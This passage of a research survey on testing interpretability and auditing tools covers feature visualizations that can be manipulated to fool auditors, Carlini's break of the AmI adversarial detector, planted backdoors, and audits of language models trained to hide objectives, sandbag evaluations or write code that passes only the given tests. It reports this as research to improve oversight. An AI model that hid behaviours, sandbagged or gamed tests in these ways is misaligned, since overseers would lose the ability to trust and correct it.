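Manipulating the pictures for the whole last layer of InceptionV1 this way lowered the model's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method made all 512 neurons in a layer of ResNet50 produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. A company could do this to hide something from an outside auditor, though developers have no reason to do it to a model they are debugging.

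Geirhos and colleagues also tested synthetic pictures from an unmanipulated network, InceptionV1. If a synthetic picture for the class "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats do. They measured this on a scale where 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic pictures scored about 0 in the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose above that only in the last third. The test covered pictures for the network's output classes, so pictures for neurons in the middle of the network may be better or worse.

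Synthetic pictures also have a theoretical limit, because at best they show what activates a neuron most and least. Two neurons could both reach their maximum of 1 on one picture and their minimum of 0 on another, yet respond to the same photograph with 0.95 and 0.05. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong assumptions about the network, no way of interpreting the two pictures is guaranteed to predict responses better than always guessing the midpoint, 0.5. This is a worst case, and Borowski and colleagues found that in practice people can often predict responses from synthetic pictures. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

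### One neuron with three meanings

Real examples can mislead too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia dataset began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. An analyst with only one of these datasets could easily have given the neuron a confident but wrong label.

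To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) but only 4 of 29 random sets (14%). Across the study's four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

In the most important comparison, the researchers ranked sentences by a random combination of all 768 numbers in the embedding (a random direction) instead of by one neuron. There is no reason to expect such a combination to have a simple meaning, but both annotators found a pattern for 27 of the 33 combinations (82%). A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron represents that pattern.

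The geometry of the embeddings helps explain this. BERT places similar sentences close together, so nearly any direction leads to some cluster of similar sentences. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the same direction can lead to different topics in different datasets. Suppose questions about songs lie near (5, 0) and other questions near (0, 0), while historical sentences lie near (5, 20) and other Wikipedia sentences near (0, 20). The sentences with the highest first coordinate are about songs in one dataset and history in the other, although the two groups are 20 apart.

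Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. This advice also applies to newer methods. For example, the label for Claude 3.5 Haiku's "bomb" feature was misleading because it was based on a narrow collection of passages.

### Switching neurons off

Even an accurate label doesn't show that a neuron caused a failure. *Ablation* tests this by switching off part of the model and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In the panda example, an analyst could switch off the feature map for monkey faces while the network processes the attacked image. If the answer is still "monkey", the attack doesn't depend on that map alone. The analyst could also restore the ear map's original activations to see whether that is enough to correct the answer.

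Ablation can miss a real cause when a network has several neurons for the same job, like the two maps for a deer's head that caused a problem for AEVis. Suppose the network classifies an image as a deer whenever the two maps' activations add up to more than 2, and both activations are 3. Switching off either map leaves a sum of 3, so the classification changes only if both are switched off. An analyst who tests one map at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the classification.

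*Backup neurons* are harder to notice because they do little until another neuron is switched off, and then produce much the same output in its place. An analyst can look for them by switching off a neuron and measuring which other activations rise, and by switching off neurons in groups.

Ablation can also suggest a false cause, because it may put the network in a state that no real input produces. Suppose a map's activation a is between 4 and 6 for every natural image, and a later neuron that supports "monkey" computes max(4 − a, 0). The neuron's output is then 0 for every natural image. Setting a to 0 raises the output to 4, which may change the network's answer to "monkey" even though the connection never affects a natural image. Setting a to its average, 5, avoids this problem because the output stays at 0.

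The Vi-CD method for vision transformers takes its replacement signals from a photograph edited to remove the object, which should produce fairly realistic values. But a value that is realistic for one neuron may never occur together with the current values of the others. Comparing the result with the effect of ablating the same number of random neurons, as Żukowska and colleagues did with random circuits, shows whether the chosen neurons matter more than others or the network is easy to disrupt.

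Researchers disagree about how misleading it can be to intervene more precisely, by replacing a model's activations only along chosen directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that this can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, creating the illusion that the model uses those directions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, respond that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the first paper's definition, and that its practical examples result from how the experiments were trained and evaluated. Either way, a successful intervention shows only that a change can alter the answer, and the model may normally reach its answer in another way.

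### A detector that relied on meaningful neurons

Researchers can also test an explanation by building a defence on it. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, assumed that a face recognition network identifies a normal face through features that people can name, such as eyes and noses, while an attack works through neurons without such meanings. Their detector, AmI, first finds the neurons for each facial feature. For the nose, it pastes different noses onto one face and records which neurons change. It then pastes one nose onto different faces and records which neurons stay nearly the same. Neurons that meet both conditions are called *witnesses* for the nose.

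AmI then makes a copy of the network in which the witnesses are stronger and other neurons weaker. If the copy and the original identify a face differently, AmI flags the image as an attack. Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of attacks, averaged over seven types, and wrongly flagged 9.91% of normal images.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) has a one-word abstract, "No." Carlini attacked the original network without taking the AmI detector into account, and repeated the attack with different wrong identities until the network and AmI's copy of it gave the same wrong answer. This eventually worked for every image, so the detection rate fell to 0%. The median number of attempts was 25, so AmI stopped most individual attempts, but that is little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Carlini expected an attack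 designed specifically against AmI to be much more efficient.

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) later found that AmI's performance depends heavily on β, the setting that controls how much it strengthens the witnesses. For a neuron two standard deviations above the minimum, the default of 60 multiplies the activation by about 1.18, while a value of 5 multiplies it by about 1.48. With the default, AmI detected 19% to 66% of attacks, depending on the type. Ma and Ye could reproduce the original paper's rates of 85% to 98% only by choosing β separately for each type of attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack in advance.

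With β at 5, AmI also detected three attacked images that had evaded it at the default setting. However, it flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that the original network had identified correctly, so it would probably have flagged those three even if it could not distinguish attacked images from normal ones.

AmI's witness neurons may still correspond to noses and eyes, but the further claim that attacks bypass such neurons in a detectable way failed when tested. After using Bluff, Das and colleagues suggested a defence that blocks the route through the neurons for blue birds. That defence would have to pass the same kind of test.

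### What user studies measured

Developers have mostly evaluated visual tools by describing what experts did with them. The two experts who helped Liu and colleagues design AEVis over several rounds of prototypes also carried out its case studies. The paper on Bluff contains usage scenarios but no user study. NeuroBreak's evaluation was better because it involved three experts who had no part in the design. But none of these evaluations measured how well people could explain an attack without the tool.

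*Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) took a more quantitative approach with AdvEx, a tool for teaching beginners about adversarial examples. AdvEx shows the accuracy of two image classifiers before and after an attack, with a slider for the attack's strength. Two maps beside these show the classifiers' embeddings. Each image is a circle with its left half coloured by true class and its right half by predicted class, so a circle with two colours marks an error. As the attack gets stronger, the circles move and change colour. Clicking one shows the original image, the added noise, the attacked image and the model's confidence in each class.

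The researchers recruited 12 people who knew some machine learning but little or nothing about attacks. Participants first took a quiz with four questions on basic machine learning and five on material that AdvEx teaches. They then had five minutes for a tutorial and up to 30 minutes to explore the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR10 images. The final quiz repeated the nine questions and added ten new ones on AdvEx's material. The researchers excluded two participants who got fewer than half of the basic questions right in the first quiz, but also reported the results for all 12.

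| Average quiz score | Before, 10 people | After, 10 people | Before, all 12 | After, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic questions | 85.0% | 82.5% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| Questions on material in AdvEx | 50.0% | 93.3% | 51.7% | 90.0% |
| Whole quiz | 65.6% | 91.1% | 62.0% | 87.3% |

Participants' scores on the taught material improved significantly (p = 0.00011 with and without the two excluded people). Their scores on the basic questions hardly changed, so the improvement did not come just from getting better at taking quizzes. They also rated the tool highly, with a median of 6 out of 7 for how much they had learned.

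Participants clearly learned something during the session, but not necessarily from the visualizations, because AdvEx also contains written explanations of attacks and the study had no control group. According to You, Tse and Zhao, no existing tool offers a fair comparison. They also left out a comparison with ordinary teaching, because AdvEx is meant to supplement it. But a second group could have read AdvEx's text for the same length of time, which would have shown what the maps and animations add. The first quiz may also have helped, by showing participants what to look for.

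Seven experts, six of them with teaching experience, separately used AdvEx to explore two attacks on four models. They all considered it valuable for learners. Their opinion is useful evidence about the design, but the experts did not measure learning.

A quiz on known facts is also easier to score than a diagnosis. Among the studies of debugging tools, Johnson and colleagues' study of groups of errors came closer to testing diagnosis because it checked participants' hypotheses against the model.

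### Finding planted flaws in image classifiers

Researchers can make diagnosis easier to score by planting a flaw themselves. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors, which they call trojans, in a ResNet50 image classifier. Small pictures triggered four of them. For example, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made the network label the photograph "bullfrog". Another four responded to photographs redrawn in a certain style, such as the texture of wood. The last four responded to ordinary objects, so the network might label a photograph containing a fork "cicada".

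The researchers then used nine methods to synthesise pictures that might reveal the triggers. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random among the eight options, only about 42% recognised it (0.42 + 0.58/8 ≈ 0.49). All the methods failed on the style triggers. Showing people the results of all nine methods together gave the best average, though not by a statistically significant margin.

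Casper and colleagues made a comparison that matters for tools that display internal neurons. They synthesised pictures for the network's output neuron for the target class and for the ten neurons in the previous layer that most increased that output. The pictures for the internal neurons helped people less than those for the output neuron. The researchers suggest this is because a trigger usually activates a pattern across many neurons, and individual neurons also respond to many irrelevant things.

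They also tested 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction. These methods had a big advantage because the images already contained the triggers, but most still struggled to locate a trigger better than a simple program that highlights edges.

A follow-up competition, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), produced a new record on the 12 known backdoors. It also challenged entrants to identify four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) by any means. Of the five entries, two identified all four, two identified three and one identified only the spoon. This is strong evidence that such methods can find unknown flaws, because the entrants had no list of options. However, both entries that found all four compared the network with a clean version, which an auditor may not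 have. The style triggers remained undetected.

### Searching for hidden behaviours in language models

Similar tests exist for language models. In a 2025 test that *AuditBench* cites, three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team did much worse on a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where it had to decide which of five models were hiding their abilities during evaluations. The team judged only one model correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. When it was also allowed to train the models, it judged two correctly.

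Coin tosses would average 2.5 correct answers, though five models and one team are too few for a precise estimate. The other side had given some models strange habits, such as using double negatives, to provoke false alarms. Probes trained to detect deception correctly flagged one of the guilty models, but the strange habits also triggered them, so the team didn't know when to trust the probes.

AI agents can repeat such tests many times, with and without each tool. In *AuditBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

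| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes the openings of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
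| Chat, plus changes to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

The "honesty" tool, which changes the target's activations, often made the target report faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In other cases, a tool found relevant evidence that the agent failed to interpret. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

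Some tools also clearly helped. With chat alone, the agent discovered one group's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 of 16 with *activation oracles*, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. Two of the prompting tools did slightly better, with 15. A more capable agent might make better use of the internal tools.

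The scoring in *AuditBench* doesn't penalise wrong guesses, although a developer would have to investigate each one and there can be many. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model audited 32 medical prediction models, seeing only their predictions. It found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported failed a check against the prediction model.

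### Scoring discoveries that nobody planned

A good argument for expert case studies is that planted flaws test a different skill from open-ended discovery. The security researcher who noticed NeuroBreak's reversal neurons had no predetermined answer to find. A multiple-choice question supplies the hypothesis, and forming one may be the hardest part of real debugging. *AuditBench* doesn't list possible answers, but an agent gets no credit for discovering a real problem that nobody planted.

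Casper and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that networks learn backdoors unusually strongly, so they may be much easier to find than natural flaws. They also say it is unclear how much a poor score on their test counts against a tool. Discoveries that are difficult to score in advance should still be tested afterwards. A correct explanation should predict what happens when somebody changes the input.

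Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, turned this idea into a test that doesn't need planted flaws. They collected unexpected behaviours from language models and had an AI agent investigate each one by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 was shown a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

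The researchers used these experiments to test three kinds of tool for reading activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. A second AI agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of the tools up to five times. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it shifted by no more than 15.

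None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models or for agents from any of the three companies. They still didn't help after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the agents used them. The tools sometimes revealed useful information, but they misled the agents or missed the relevant facts often enough to cancel the benefit. Their outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly described one as causing the other only 0.6% of the time.

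*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, calls it an open challenge to make such tools give agents a real advantage. Karvonen and colleagues' result doesn't cover ablation or other interventions, which they excluded because an agent could use them to approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result also concerns AI agents and language models, so people who study image classifiers with AEVis or Bluff may do better.

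A similar experiment could settle that. One group of analysts would use AEVis, and another would see only the clean and attacked images with the network's predictions. Both groups would predict which patches of the original panda image, pasted into the attacked image, would restore the correct answer. The researchers would then paste in each patch and count each group's correct predictions.
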